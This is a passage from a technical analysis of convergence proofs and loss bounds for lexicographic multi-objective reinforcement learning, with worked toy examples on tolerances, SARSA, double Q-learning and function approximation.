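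The tolerance has to be small only relative to the differences in the task, although Tercan and Prabhu describe the method as requiring very small tolerances. A tolerance of 0.5 is fine if the smallest non-zero difference is 1. But this minimum is taken over every state and objective, so one small non-zero difference anywhere forces a small tolerance everywhere. The supplement relaxes this requirement by allowing a separate tolerance for each state and objective, which has to be smaller only than the differences there.

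### How the kept sets become fixed

The proof is by induction over the objectives. It assumes that the learned values $Q_1,\dots,Q_{i-1}$ converge to the true ones and shows that $Q_i$ then converges to its true value too. Objective 1 needs no such assumption because no filter comes before it. For the others, the essential step is showing that the learned kept set $A_{i-1}(s)$ becomes exactly equal to the correct set $A^*_{i-1}(s)$ after a finite time.

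Skalse and colleagues assert this step in a sentence, but it depends on how we read condition 5, so we work it out here. Let $j$ be an objective above $i$, and suppose the filters above $j$ already keep the right actions. Let $e$ be the largest error in $Q_j$, and let $g$ be the smallest non-zero difference between true values. The highest estimate among the remaining actions is within $e$ of the true best value.

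- An action that truly ties for best has an estimate at most $2e$ below the highest one. The filter keeps it if $2e\le\tau$.
- An action that is truly worse has an estimate at least $g-2e$ below the highest one. The filter removes it if $g-2e>\tau$.

The filter is therefore certain to make no mistakes once

$$e<\tfrac12\min(\tau,\;g-\tau)$$

With the non-zero version of condition 5, both $\tau$ and $g-\tau$ are positive, so the filters tolerate a small error in $Q_j$. Since $Q_j$ converges, its error eventually falls below this tolerance and stays there. Because there are finitely many states and objectives, there is a single time $T$ after which every filter above objective $i$ keeps exactly the right actions. $T$ varies from run to run, and the agent can't detect when it has passed.

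The argument still holds when actions tie, because only differences between the best remaining action and a worse remaining one matter. If three safety values are 0, −1 and −1.001, the smallest non-zero difference is 0.001, but any positive tolerance below 1 eventually gives the right set. Condition 5 is therefore somewhat stricter than the proof requires, even when it allows ties.

Three manoeuvres, a, b and c, have true safety values of 0, 0 and −1, and progress values of 1, 3 and 9. Manoeuvres a and b tie on safety and b makes more progress, so b is the right choice. Suppose the progress estimates are exact, but the current safety estimates are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.90.

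| Tolerance | Lowest safety estimate allowed | Kept set after safety | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.03 | a | a |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | a, b | b |
| 0.95 | −0.97 | a, b, c | c |

The smallest non-zero difference is 1, so all three tolerances satisfy condition 5 and eventually lead to b. At this point in training, however, only 0.5 leads to b. A tolerance of 0.01 separates two actions that are truly tied, and 0.95 keeps an action that is much less safe.

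The formula guarantees that the kept set is right once every error is below 0.25 for a tolerance of 0.5, 0.025 for a tolerance of 0.95, and 0.005 for a tolerance of 0.01. The largest error here is 0.10, which meets only the first limit. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, the agent needs about 2,500 times as much data with a tolerance of 0.01 as with 0.5.

With zero tolerance, there might be no such time $T$. In a noisy task, the estimates of a and b could keep overtaking each other as both approach 0, and the progress value that the agent passes back to earlier states would keep switching between 1 and 3.

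### From fixed sets to convergence

Once the kept sets are fixed, the rest of the proof resembles the one for ordinary Q-learning. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) gave a rigorous convergence proof for Q-learning and related methods. Singh and colleagues later extended the underlying result to cover SARSA, and Skalse and colleagues use the extended result almost unchanged.

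The result concerns errors. Let $\beta_t(s,a)=Q_{i,t}(s,a)-q_i(s,a)$ be the error of a table entry at time $t$, and let $F_t(s,a)$ be the error of the target that the agent learns from. An update then mixes the two:

$$\beta_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\beta_t(s,a)+\alpha_t\,F_t(s,a)$$

Suppose the table is finite, the learning rates satisfy condition 4, and the variance of $F_t$ is at most a constant times $(1+\max|\beta_t|)^2$. Then all errors converge to zero with probability one if there is a number $\kappa<1$ such that

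$$\max_{s,a}\left|\mathbb{E}[F_t(s,a)]\right|\le\kappa\,\max_{s,a}|\beta_t(s,a)|+c_t,\qquad c_t\to0$$

where the expectation is conditional on everything that has happened so far.

To see why, suppose $\kappa=0.9$ and every entry is within 10 of its true value. Without $c_t$, the targets are on average within 9, so after enough updates every entry is within a little more than 9. The targets are then within about 8.1, and the errors keep shrinking towards zero. Singh and colleagues added the term $c_t$, which allows the targets to have an additional error that fades over time. A lexicographic learner needs this term because its kept sets are wrong at first.

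It remains to check the inequality for the restricted rule. After time $T$, the maximum in the target runs over the correct set $A^*_{i-1}(s')$, as does the maximum in the definition of $q_i$. The expected rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[F_t(s,a)]=\gamma_i\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'\in A^*_{i-1}(s')}Q_{i,t}(s',a')-\max_{a'\in A^*_{i-1}(s')}q_i(s',a')\right]$$

The maximum estimated value and the maximum true value over the same set of actions differ by at most the largest error for any one action. If two actions have estimated values of 5 and 7 and true values of 6 and 6.5, the maxima differ by 0.5, while the estimate for the first action is off by 1. The expected target error is therefore at most $\gamma_i$ times the largest error in the table, and the inequality holds with $\kappa=\gamma_i$.

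This comparison works only if both maxima are taken over the same set. If the safety filter in the tie example wrongly kept manoeuvre c, the best progress value would be 9 instead of 3. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target one step earlier would be 5.4 too high even if every progress estimate were exact. In the proof, $c_t$ contains such errors and is zero after $T$. $Q_i$ therefore converges to $q_i$, and the induction proceeds to objective $i+1$. After the last objective, the kept set is $A^*_m(s)$ in every state. As exploration fades, the agent's policy becomes lexicographically optimal.

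The proof gives no bound on $T$, and errors from before $T$ can persist long afterwards. Suppose the tied state comes right after a merge, and the safety filter wrongly keeps only action a for the first 1,000 updates. The progress target for merging is then $0.9\times1=0.9$ instead of $0.9\times3=2.7$. With a learning rate of $1/n$, the entry is the average of all its targets, so after 100,000 updates it is still 0.018 too low. Convergence may start later for objectives further down the list, since the argument for objective 3 applies only once the filters on objectives 1 and 2 are both right.

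Without discounting, $\gamma_i=1$ and the inequality no longer shows that errors shrink. Skalse and colleagues instead use the requirement that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. They group the states by their distance from the end. Terminal states form the first group, and each later group contains the remaining states where every action has some chance of reaching an earlier group in one step. Every state belongs to a group, because otherwise each leftover state would have an action that is certain to lead to another leftover state, and a policy made of such actions would never end. We then give more distant states larger weights and divide each error by the weight of its state. Suppose the non-terminal states are either near, with weight 2, or far, with weight 3, and every action has an even chance of moving one group closer to the end and otherwise leads to a far state.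 If the errors are at most 2 in near states and 3 in far ones, the expected target errors are at most $0.5\times0+0.5\times3=1.5$ and $0.5\times2+0.5\times3=2.5$. The bound on the weighted errors falls from 1 to 5/6, so the targets are again more accurate than the table.

### A gap in the argument for SARSA

SARSA learns from the action that the agent takes next, so continued exploration would lower the values it learns. Singh and colleagues' proof for a single reward therefore requires the agent to choose the highest-valued action in the limit. In a three-state example from their paper, the best action in one state changes if the agent explores half the time, because it would then often take a low-reward action in a later state.

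Even without exploration, a lexicographic agent doesn't always take the highest-valued action for objective $i$, because it chooses from the final kept set, which may include actions up to $\tau$ below the best one on that objective. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues nevertheless treat the value of the chosen action as equal, in the limit, to the maximum. That would be justified if $Q_i$ had already converged, since only true ties would then be within the tolerance, but this step is supposed to prove that $Q_i$ converges.

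A small example shows that this can lead to the wrong policy. A task has one non-terminal state and two actions, and both objectives have a discount factor of 0.9.

| Action | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.1 | −1 | Return to the same state |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | The episode ends |

Continuing forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ on objective 1 and stopping is worth 0, so the optimal policy continues. The true values on objective 2 are −10 and 1. The smallest non-zero difference is therefore 1, and a tolerance of 0.5 satisfies condition 5.

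All estimates start at zero. Both actions pass the filter on objective 1, and the agent soon learns that stopping is better on objective 2. From then on it continues only when it explores, and it nearly always stops at the next step. SARSA's target for continuing is then $0.1+0.9\times0=0.1$. This is within 0.5 of the value of stopping, so both actions still pass the filter and the agent keeps stopping. More experience doesn't help, because 0.1 is the correct value of continuing once and then stopping. Expected SARSA can get stuck in the same way.

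The restricted rule avoids this because its target for continuing is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the best value in the state, whatever the agent does next. The estimate climbs towards 1, and once it passes 0.5 the filter removes stopping. SARSA would also avoid the problem here if the tolerance were below 0.1. SARSA needs a tolerance that is small compared with the differences under the agent's current behaviour, which can be much smaller than those under the optimal policy. So if condition 5 refers to non-zero differences, the theorem holds for the restricted rule but needs a stricter limit on the tolerance for SARSA and Expected SARSA.

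### The shorter proof for double Q-learning

Q-learning can meet all the conditions for convergence and still have values that are far off after a long time. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt tested it on roulette, with 170 possible bets that lose about five cents per dollar on average and the option of walking away, which earns nothing. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action once, Q-learning with a learning rate of $1/n$ valued every bet at more than $20. Double Q-learning approached the right values much faster. If money were the top objective, an agent with Q-learning's values and a tolerance of a few cents would rule out walking away, the only action that doesn't lose money on average.

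Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the lexicographic version of double Q-learning the same guarantee under the same five conditions. The proof is again by induction, with a time $T$ after which all the filters above objective $i$ are right. From then on, the two tables for objective $i$ receive the same updates as they would in ordinary double Q-learning on a smaller process, where only the actions in $A^*_{i-1}(s)$ are available in each state $s$. Ordinary double Q-learning converges to the best values in that smaller process, which are $q_i$ by definition. The agent may still explore actions outside the smaller process, but their entries don't affect the targets for objective $i$ or its filter.

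We can't restart the convergence theorem at $T$, the time when the sets last change, because whether a change is the last one depends on the future. Instead, for any fixed time $N$, we can imagine a second learner that copies the tables at $N$, receives the same experience as the first and uses the correct sets from then on. This second learner converges with probability one, and the real learner has the same values whenever $T\le N$. Every run in which $T$ is finite has such an $N$, so the real learner converges in almost all of these runs. The same argument gives a shorter proof for the restricted rule, based on Li and Czarnecki's observation that learning objective $i$ becomes ordinary Q-learning once the objectives above it have converged.

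Van Hasselt's own proof applies the result about errors twice. With two tables, A and B, the error in A's target is the error that ordinary Q-learning would have, plus

$$\gamma\left(Q^B(s',a^*)-Q^A(s',a^*)\right)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action according to A. The first application shows that the two tables converge to each other. They do so because a random choice decides which one to update, and the expected target for their difference is at most $\gamma$ times the largest current difference. The extra term therefore fades and can serve as $c_t$ in the second application, which shows that A converges to the true values.

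This proof assumes a discount factor below 1. Skalse and colleagues rely on a broader statement that includes undiscounted tasks, but they don't prove it, so the undiscounted half of Theorem 2 has less support than the rest. The undiscounted case could probably be proved using the weighted errors from Theorem 1, since van Hasselt's bound on the difference between the tables also averages over next states.

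## What is guaranteed when the tolerance is not known to be small enough

The convergence theorem requires a tolerance smaller than the action gaps in the task, which are unknown before learning. Skalse and colleagues expect their algorithm to behave well as long as the tolerance is small. They support this with Proposition 1, which bounds the loss on the two most important objectives for any positive tolerance.

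### How small losses add up

The proposition rests on Lemma 3 in the paper's supplement, which concerns an agent that loses a little at every step. Write $v_\pi(s)$ for the discounted reward to expect when following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. Suppose that in every state, a second policy $\pi'$ takes an action that would cost at most $\delta$ if the agent went straight back to $\pi$ afterwards:

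$$q_\pi(s,\pi'(s))\ge v_\pi(s)-\delta$$

The agent doesn't go back to $\pi$, so it pays this cost again and again. The lemma limits the total:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

To prove it, let $\pi_n$ be the policy that follows $\pi'$ for the first $n$ steps and $\pi$ from then on, so that $\pi_0=\pi$. The policies $\pi_n$ and $\pi_{n+1}$ behave identically for $n$ steps. Then $\pi_{n+1}$ takes one more action from $\pi'$ before returning to $\pi$. That action costs at most $\delta$, and it comes $n$ steps ahead, so

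$$J(\pi_n)-J(\pi_{n+1})\le\gamma^n\delta$$

Adding these inequalities for $n=0,\dots,N-1$ gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_N)\le\delta\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1})\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

$\pi_N$ and $\pi'$ differ only in rewards at least $N$ steps ahead. The total weight of those rewards tends to zero as $N$ grows, so $J(\pi_N)$ tends to $J(\pi')$, which proves the lemma. The printed proof by Skalse and colleagues seems to swap the two policies in the definition of $\pi_n$, and the index and exponent in its sum are wrong, but the lemma is correct.

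A task with one non-terminal state shows that the total can be this large. The discount factor is 0.9 for both objectives.

| Action | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 0 | The episode ends |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | Return to the same state |

On objective 1, going is worth 1, and waiting one step before going is worth 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.1, the filter keeps both actions, and the agent waits because waiting is better on objective 2. It is then in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting and never collects the reward of 1. The value of 0.9 is correct only for an agent that goes after one wait. The losses from each wait are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$.

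With any tolerance below 0.1, the agent goes immediately and loses nothing. This threshold depends on the discount factor, because waiting one step reduces the return by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to make the agent wait forever.

The lemma gives the worst case, in which the agent uses up the whole tolerance at every step. In many tasks, the agent can lose value at fewer steps. If it can only do so at a merge ten steps ahead, where it loses 0.02 in safety, the total loss at $\gamma=0.9$ is about 0.007.

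### The limit for objectives 1 and 2

Proposition 1 assumes the first four conditions of the convergence theorem and any tolerance $\tau>0$. Let $\pi^*$ be a lexicographically optimal policy and $\pi_t$ the agent's policy at time $t$. In the version that Skalse and colleagues published, the two limits are

$$J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\pi_t)\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}-x_t,\qquad J_2(\pi^*)-J_2(\pi_t)\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}-y_t$$

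where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are some sequences that tend to zero.

The minus signs are confusing but valid, because the proposition allows both sequences to be negative. If $x_t$ were always positive, the agent's loss would stay below $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ throughout training, which there is no reason to expect of an untrained agent. In the waiting task with a tolerance of 0.01, for example, $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ is 0.1, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to go loses 1, so $x_t$ must be −0.9 or lower for the inequality to hold. Plus signs and non-negative sequences would make it clearer that the loss may exceed $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ during training by an amount that shrinks to zero.

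Under the restricted rule, the target for objective 1 takes its maximum over all actions, whatever the tolerance, so $Q_1$ converges to $q_1$ as in ordinary Q-learning. If the largest error in $Q_1$ is $e$, an action that passes the filter is at most $\tau+2e$ worse than the best action in true value. Lemma 3 then limits the total loss to $(\tau+2e)/(1-\gamma)$. The term in $e$ goes to zero, as does the loss from exploration.

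Once the errors are small, the first filter keeps every action that is truly best on objective 1, and perhaps some worse ones. Every action that $\pi^*$ could take is therefore still available when the agent turns to objective 2, so the best available policy for objective 2 earns at least $J_2(\pi^*)$. The agent loses at most about $\tau$ per step compared with that policy, so Lemma 3 applies again. The agent may do far better than $\pi^*$ on objective 2 by doing worse on objective 1. In the waiting task, it earns 10 on objective 2 and $\pi^*$ earns 0.

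With the collision reward used earlier, every policy's safety value lies between −1 and 0, so no policy can lose more than 1. The proposition is therefore informative only if $\tau$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. Li and Czarnecki trained with a safety tolerance of 0.2, which is too large for the proposition to be informative at any discount factor of 0.8 or more.

A designer can also use the formula to choose $\tau$ from the largest acceptable total loss. For a loss of at most 0.05 at $\gamma=0.99$, it gives $\tau=0.05\times0.01=0.0005$, which requires no knowledge of the action gaps. Learning is slow with this tolerance, because the filter reliably keeps tied actions only once their safety estimates are within 0.00025 of the true values.

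The proposition allows $\gamma=1$ (no discounting) if every policy reaches a terminal state, but $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ is then infinite, so it gives no limit on the loss. The argument behind Lemma 3 still works in this case and limits the loss to $\tau$ times the expected number of steps in an episode. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of slack in an algorithm that plans with a known model. Every run stops after a fixed number of steps $H$, so a slack of $\varepsilon$ worsens the top objective by at most $H\varepsilon$.

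### Why objective 3 has no such limit

The argument for objective 2 depends on the optimal actions still being available when objective 2 makes its choice. By the time the agent reaches objective 3, they may be gone. Take a single decision between two actions, after which the episode ends, with a tolerance of 0.1 for every objective:

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
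| a | 1.00 | 0.50 | 10 |
| b | 0.95 | 0.70 | −100 |

The lexicographic optimum is a, because it is better on objective 1. The first filter requires at least 0.90 and keeps both actions. On objective 2, b's value raises the threshold to 0.60, which removes a. The agent takes b and loses 110 on objective 3. Replacing −100 with −1,000,000 would not change the choice, so no formula in $\tau$ and $\gamma$ alone can limit the loss.

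Lowering the tolerance from 0.3 could make the result on objective 3 much worse before it gets better. At a tolerance of 0.2, the second filter keeps a as well, since 0.50 is exactly 0.2 below 0.70, and objective 3 then selects a. A tolerance below 0.05 also gives a, because the first filter removes b. Only the tolerances in between lead to b.

Li and Czarnecki give a limit that covers every objective. Let $\Pi_i$ now be the relaxed set of policies whose actions all pass the first $i$ filters, using true values. With a positive tolerance, their result is that every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_i$ satisfies

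$$v_i^\pi(s)\ge\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}v_i^{\pi'}(s)-\frac{\tau_i}{1-\gamma_i}$$

in every state, where $v_i^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ on objective $i$. This is Lemma 3 applied to the actions that remain after $i-1$ filters. They print a strict inequality, but the waiting task shows that the two sides can be equal: the waiting policy has a value of 0 on objective 1, and the right-hand side is $1-1=0$.

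This limit applies to the loss relative to the best policy in the relaxed set, so it doesn't contradict the example. There, only the policy that takes b remains after two filters, so its loss on objective 3 is zero by this measure, although it is 110 relative to the exact lexicographic optimum. For objective 1 the two measures coincide, because $\Pi_0$ contains every policy. For objective 2 the relaxed set contains the exact optimum, so the limit implies the one in Proposition 1. From objective 3 on, the limit guarantees only that the agent does well relative to the best policy that the earlier filters left.

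Even this guarantee depends on measuring the tolerance from the best action. Li and Czarnecki warn that with a fixed threshold, policies that pass can be arbitrarily bad. If going earned a reward of 100 in the waiting task and the threshold were 5, waiting would be worth 90 and would pass every time, and the agent would end up with nothing. A tolerance of 5 would rule out waiting immediately, because waiting is worth 10 less than going.

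Protecting objective 3 requires knowing more about the task. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), which studies repeated choices among fixed options with ranked rewards, uses a number $\lambda$ to measure how sharply the objectives conflict. Compared with the optimal option, any other option can gain at most $\lambda$ times as much on an objective as it loses on the worst-affected higher-ranked objective. In the example, b gains 0.20 on objective 2 and loses 0.05 on objective 1, so $\lambda$ must be at least 4.

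Suppose it is exactly 4. An action that loses at most 0.1 on objective 1 can beat a by at most 0.4 on objective 2. If we raise the tolerance on objective 2 to 0.4, the filter can't remove a, so a can still be chosen based on objective 3. By the same reasoning, a fourth objective would require a tolerance of 1.6 on objective 3, so the tolerances grow quickly.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for every objective with a parameter of this kind, for tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Over $K$ episodes, the total shortfall on objective $i$ grows roughly as $\sqrt K$, so the average per episode tends to zero. The bound also contains the factor $1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{i-1}$, which for $\lambda=4$ is 1, 5 and 21 for the first three objectives. But $\lambda$ depends on the differences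 between policies, and a designer will seldom know it any better than the action gaps.

### Policies that never settle

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's policy may oscillate if the tolerance is too large. Under the restricted rule, this can happen when an action lies exactly at the edge of the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and rewards on objective 1 are noisy. In some state, action c has true values of 1 on both objectives, while action b has 0.9 on the first and 10 on the second. As the estimates approach the truth, the estimated difference between b and c on objective 1 can keep crossing 0.1, so b keeps leaving and re-entering the kept set.

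This affects earlier states, which exposes a small gap in Proposition 1. Suppose the agent first chooses between entering that state, for no immediate reward, and stopping with rewards of 0.9 on objective 1 and 5 on objective 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, both options are worth 0.9 on objective 1. The objective 2 target for entering is 9 while b is in the kept set and 0.9 while it is out. After a long period with b in the set, the estimate for entering may be well above 5. If b then drops out, the agent still enters for a while, takes c, and gets 0.9 on objective 2. Stopping, the optimal choice, would have given 5. The loss of 4.1 exceeds the proposition's limit of 1, and it can recur after each long period with b in the set.

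The limit for objective 2 therefore also needs the assumption that no action gap on objective 1 exactly equals the tolerance. An exact match would be a coincidence in most tasks. A near match is more likely, and the kept set then still becomes fixed eventually, but this may take a very long time.

SARSA can oscillate without any coincidence. In the waiting task with a tolerance of 0.2, the restricted rule gives waiting a value of 0.9, and the agent waits for ever. SARSA's target for waiting is 0.9 times the value of the next action. While the agent keeps waiting, that next action is also to wait, so the estimate shrinks. Once it falls below 0.8, the filter removes waiting and the agent goes. From then on the agent waits only when it explores, and it usually goes on the next step, which gives a target of 0.9. The estimate climbs back above 0.8 and the agent starts waiting again. A small difference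 in when training stops can therefore decide whether the final policy goes immediately or waits for ever.

### Does the limit hold for SARSA?

Proposition 1 also covers SARSA and Expected SARSA. Its proof sketch relies on the claim that the updates for objective 1 do not depend on the tolerance. This is true of the restricted rule, but SARSA learns from the action the agent takes next, which the agent chooses from a set that depends on the tolerance. SARSA's values for objective 1 may therefore never reach $q_1$.

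The limit on objective 1 survives if the policy settles down, but for another reason. Call the final policy $\pi$. SARSA's estimates are then the true values of $\pi$, and every action of $\pi$ is within $\tau$ of the best by those values. Let $D$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which $\pi$ falls short of the optimum on objective 1. In any state, the truly best action followed by $\pi$ falls short by at most $\gamma D$, because the shortfall starts one step later. The action that $\pi$ takes is at most $\tau$ worse than that. Hence $D\le\gamma D+\tau$, which rearranges to

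$$D\le\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

If the policy keeps changing, we can show only a weaker bound. SARSA's target is at most $\gamma\tau$ below the restricted rule's target for the same estimates, apart from the effect of exploration. In the long run, its values are therefore at most $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$ too low. An action that passes the filter can then be truly worse than the best by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so by Lemma 3 the total loss is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 10 instead of 1.

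For objective 2, the limit can fail even when SARSA settles. Recall the task in which SARSA, with a tolerance of 0.5, learned to stop for a reward of 0 on objective 1, although continuing for ever was worth 1 (and −10 on objective 2). Now put a choice in front of it:

| Action | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 0 | 20 | The choice between continuing and stopping |
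| Leave | 0.6 | 0 | The episode ends |

The true value of entering on objective 1 is $0.9\times1=0.9$, so the optimal policy enters and continues forever. On objective 2 it earns $20+0.9\times(-10)=11$. The SARSA agent would stop right after entering, so it values entering at 0 on objective 1. This is 0.6 below the value of leaving, a gap larger than the tolerance, so the filter removes the optimal action at the first step. The agent leaves and earns nothing on objective 2. Its loss of 11 exceeds the Proposition 1 bound of $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, and a larger reward for entering would increase the loss without limit.

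The restricted rule solves this task. It assigns entering a value of 0.9 on objective 1, keeps both actions in the first state and enters because of objective 2. So the second half of Proposition 1 holds for the restricted rule, except for exact matches with the tolerance. It is false in general for SARSA, and Expected SARSA also fails on this task.

### Shrinking the tolerance during training

If the tolerance tends to zero, it will eventually fall below every non-zero action gap, so the designer needn't know how small the gaps are. This would recover the exact lexicographic optimum for any number of objectives if the filters also keep all tied actions. To keep them, the tolerance must stay at least twice as large as the learning errors while both shrink.

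If the tolerance shrinks faster than that, the filter can permanently discard a tied action. Suppose two actions tie on objective 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. The first ends the episode with a reward of 0.9. The second gives no reward and leads to a state where the only action gives a reward of 0.1 and returns to the same state. That state is worth $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$, so the second action is also worth 0.9. The second action is much better on objective 2. All estimates start at zero, and in round $n$ the learner updates every entry once with a learning rate of $1/n$.

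The estimate for the repeating state improves very slowly because its target includes 90% of its own error. Round $n$ multiplies the error by $1-0.1/n$, so after $n$ rounds the error is roughly $n^{-0.1}$. After 100,000 rounds it is still about 0.3, and the estimate for the second action is almost as far off. A tolerance of $n^{-1/4}$ has fallen to 0.056 by then, so the filter removes the second action. The error stays above the tolerance from then on, since $n^{-1/4}$ falls faster than $n^{-0.1}$. The agent will take the wrong action forever, even though all its values converge. With a constant tolerance of 0.5, it would find the right action after several hundred rounds.

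A safe schedule for the tolerance requires knowing how quickly the errors shrink, which depends on the task, the discount factor and the learning rate. This rate is even harder to know for lower objectives, which may start to converge later. Skalse and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the decay of the tolerance could be tied to the speed of learning, but they did not test the idea.

Much would depend on how one measures that speed. The size of recent updates is easy to observe, but it would be a poor guide in the example. In round 100,000, the estimate for the repeating state changes by only about 0.0000003, yet it is still 0.3 too low. A tolerance that decreased at the same rate as the updates would shrink even faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

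## What can be proved when networks replace tables

Skalse and colleagues call it "straightforward" to combine their tabular algorithm with function approximators. The programming is straightforward, since LDQN replaces each table with a network and adds a replay buffer. The convergence proof doesn't transfer, and they don't claim that it does. The proof requires finitely many states, a separate entry for every state and action, and values for objective 1 that become accurate enough for the kept sets to stop changing. A network can violate all three requirements.

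### Where the table proof fails

With finitely many states, the smallest non-zero action gap is positive, and there is a single time after which every filter is right. But a car's speed and position vary continuously. Most states never come up in training, so the agent has to rely on what it learned in similar states. This violates condition 4, which requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

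The proof also assumes that each update changes only one table entry. With shared weights, an update can change other values too, and the values can diverge even with one objective and no choice of actions. A standard example has two states and one weight $w$. The estimated values are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is $w=0$. Suppose training uses only the step out of the first state, with $\gamma=0.9$. The target is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$, so raising the first state's value towards the target raises the target too. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and 100 updates take it from 1 to about 2,200. A target network doesn't prevent this. If $w$ fits the frozen target fully before each refresh, it grows by a factor of 1.8 per refresh.

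The values diverge because training uses the first state more often than the policy visits it. If the learner also trains on the second state after each such update, each pair of updates shrinks $w$ by about a third. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that this kind of learning converges if the values are linear in fixed features, the policy doesn't change, and training samples states as often as the policy visits them. In a deep Q-network the features and the policy both change, and the replay buffer holds states that older policies visited.

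In a table, objective 1 converges regardless of the other objectives, because each entry approaches the same value however often the agent updates it, as long as the updates never stop. A network of limited size fits the most common training states best, and the progress values affect which states those are by influencing where the car drives. A change in the progress values can therefore alter the safety network's errors, which alters the kept sets and then the progress targets. Using separate networks for safety and progress doesn't remove this loop.

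### How accurate the network must be

Suppose the safety network converges anyway, with every estimate within $e$ of the true value. In the table proof, $e$ tends to zero. A network of fixed size usually leaves some error, so we need to know how much the filter can tolerate.

By the argument used in the table proof, the filter is certain to keep an action that ties for best and to remove one that is worse by a gap $g$ if

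$$2e\le\tau<g-2e$$

Such a tolerance exists only if $g>4e$. For an action gap of 0.10:

| Largest error | Tolerance must be at least | Tolerance must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An error of 0.02 leaves a narrow band, and an error of 0.03 leaves nothing.

These are worst cases. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.03 and 0.03, a tolerance of 0.05 discards one of two tied actions about 2.8% of the time. Over 100 such decisions, the chance of at least one wrong exclusion is about 94%. A network's errors are similar in similar states, so a car that wrongly excludes an action may keep excluding it while the situation lasts.

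Shorter time steps require more accuracy. If braking a second late reduces safety by 0.10, braking a tenth of a second late reduces it by roughly 0.01. The largest allowable error then falls from just under 0.025 to just under 0.0025. Li and Czarnecki described their network's values as very inaccurate in practice, so there is little reason to expect either level of accuracy.

### Action gaps in a continuous state space

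Condition 5 requires one positive tolerance that is smaller than every non-zero gap. In most continuous tasks, no such tolerance exists, even if the learner knows the true values exactly.

Suppose a car is $x$ metres from an obstacle. Beyond 20 metres braking is safer than swerving, and closer than that swerving is safer. Let the difference between their true safety values be

$$q_1(x,\text{brake})-q_1(x,\text{swerve})=0.01\,(x-20)$$

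The gap is 0.01 at 21 metres, 0.001 at 20.1 metres and 0.0001 at 20.01 metres. For any positive tolerance, there are distances at which the gap is smaller than the tolerance but not zero. The same happens whenever the difference varies continuously and changes sign in a connected state space, one in which a continuous path joins any two states. Along a path from a state where the difference is positive to one where it is negative, the difference takes every value in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

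A change of sign isn't necessary. Let $G_b(s)=\max_a q_1(s,a)-q_1(s,b)$ be the amount by which action $b$ falls short of the safest action. If $b$ is among the safest actions in one state but not in another, $G_b$ is zero in the first and positive in the second. With continuous values, it also takes every value in between, so a positive tolerance can satisfy condition 5 for safety only if each action is among the safest either everywhere or nowhere. Driving doesn't meet this requirement, since braking and accelerating are each the safest choice in some states.

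The argument fails if the true values jump. If motion is perfectly predictable, a tiny difference in distance might separate certain safety from a certain crash. Random variation in grip or in other drivers' behaviour usually turns that jump into a steep but continuous change, so the argument applies.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent uses progress to choose between braking and swerving at any distance from 15 to 25 metres. Under the exact ranking, it would do so only at 20 metres. Many designers would prefer the tolerance here, because it lets them ignore small differences in safety. But the agent then doesn't converge to the lexicographically optimal policy, and the theorem doesn't cover how it behaves.

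Theories of reinforcement learning with a single reward also use action gaps. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define the minimum gap as the infimum of all positive gaps over a possibly infinite state space. They make the standard assumption that it is positive and prove a bound on regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with an optimal policy. The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the minimum gap, so the bound is useless when gaps can be arbitrarily small. This is mostly a weakness of the bound when there is one reward, because choosing an action that is worse by 0.0001 loses only 0.0001 in reward, but with ranked objectives the same difference determines which actions remain available for the next objective.

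### Small errors and large jumps

In ordinary Q-learning, changing every value at the next state by at most $e$ changes the target by at most $\gamma e$. The restricted rule keeps this bound when an objective's own values change, but not when the values of the objectives above it change. In the earlier merging example, a drift of 0.002 in one safety value removed manoeuvre b from the kept set and cut the progress target from 3.6 to 0.9, a change 1,350 times as large as the drift. Larger progress values would make this ratio larger still, so it has no fixed limit.

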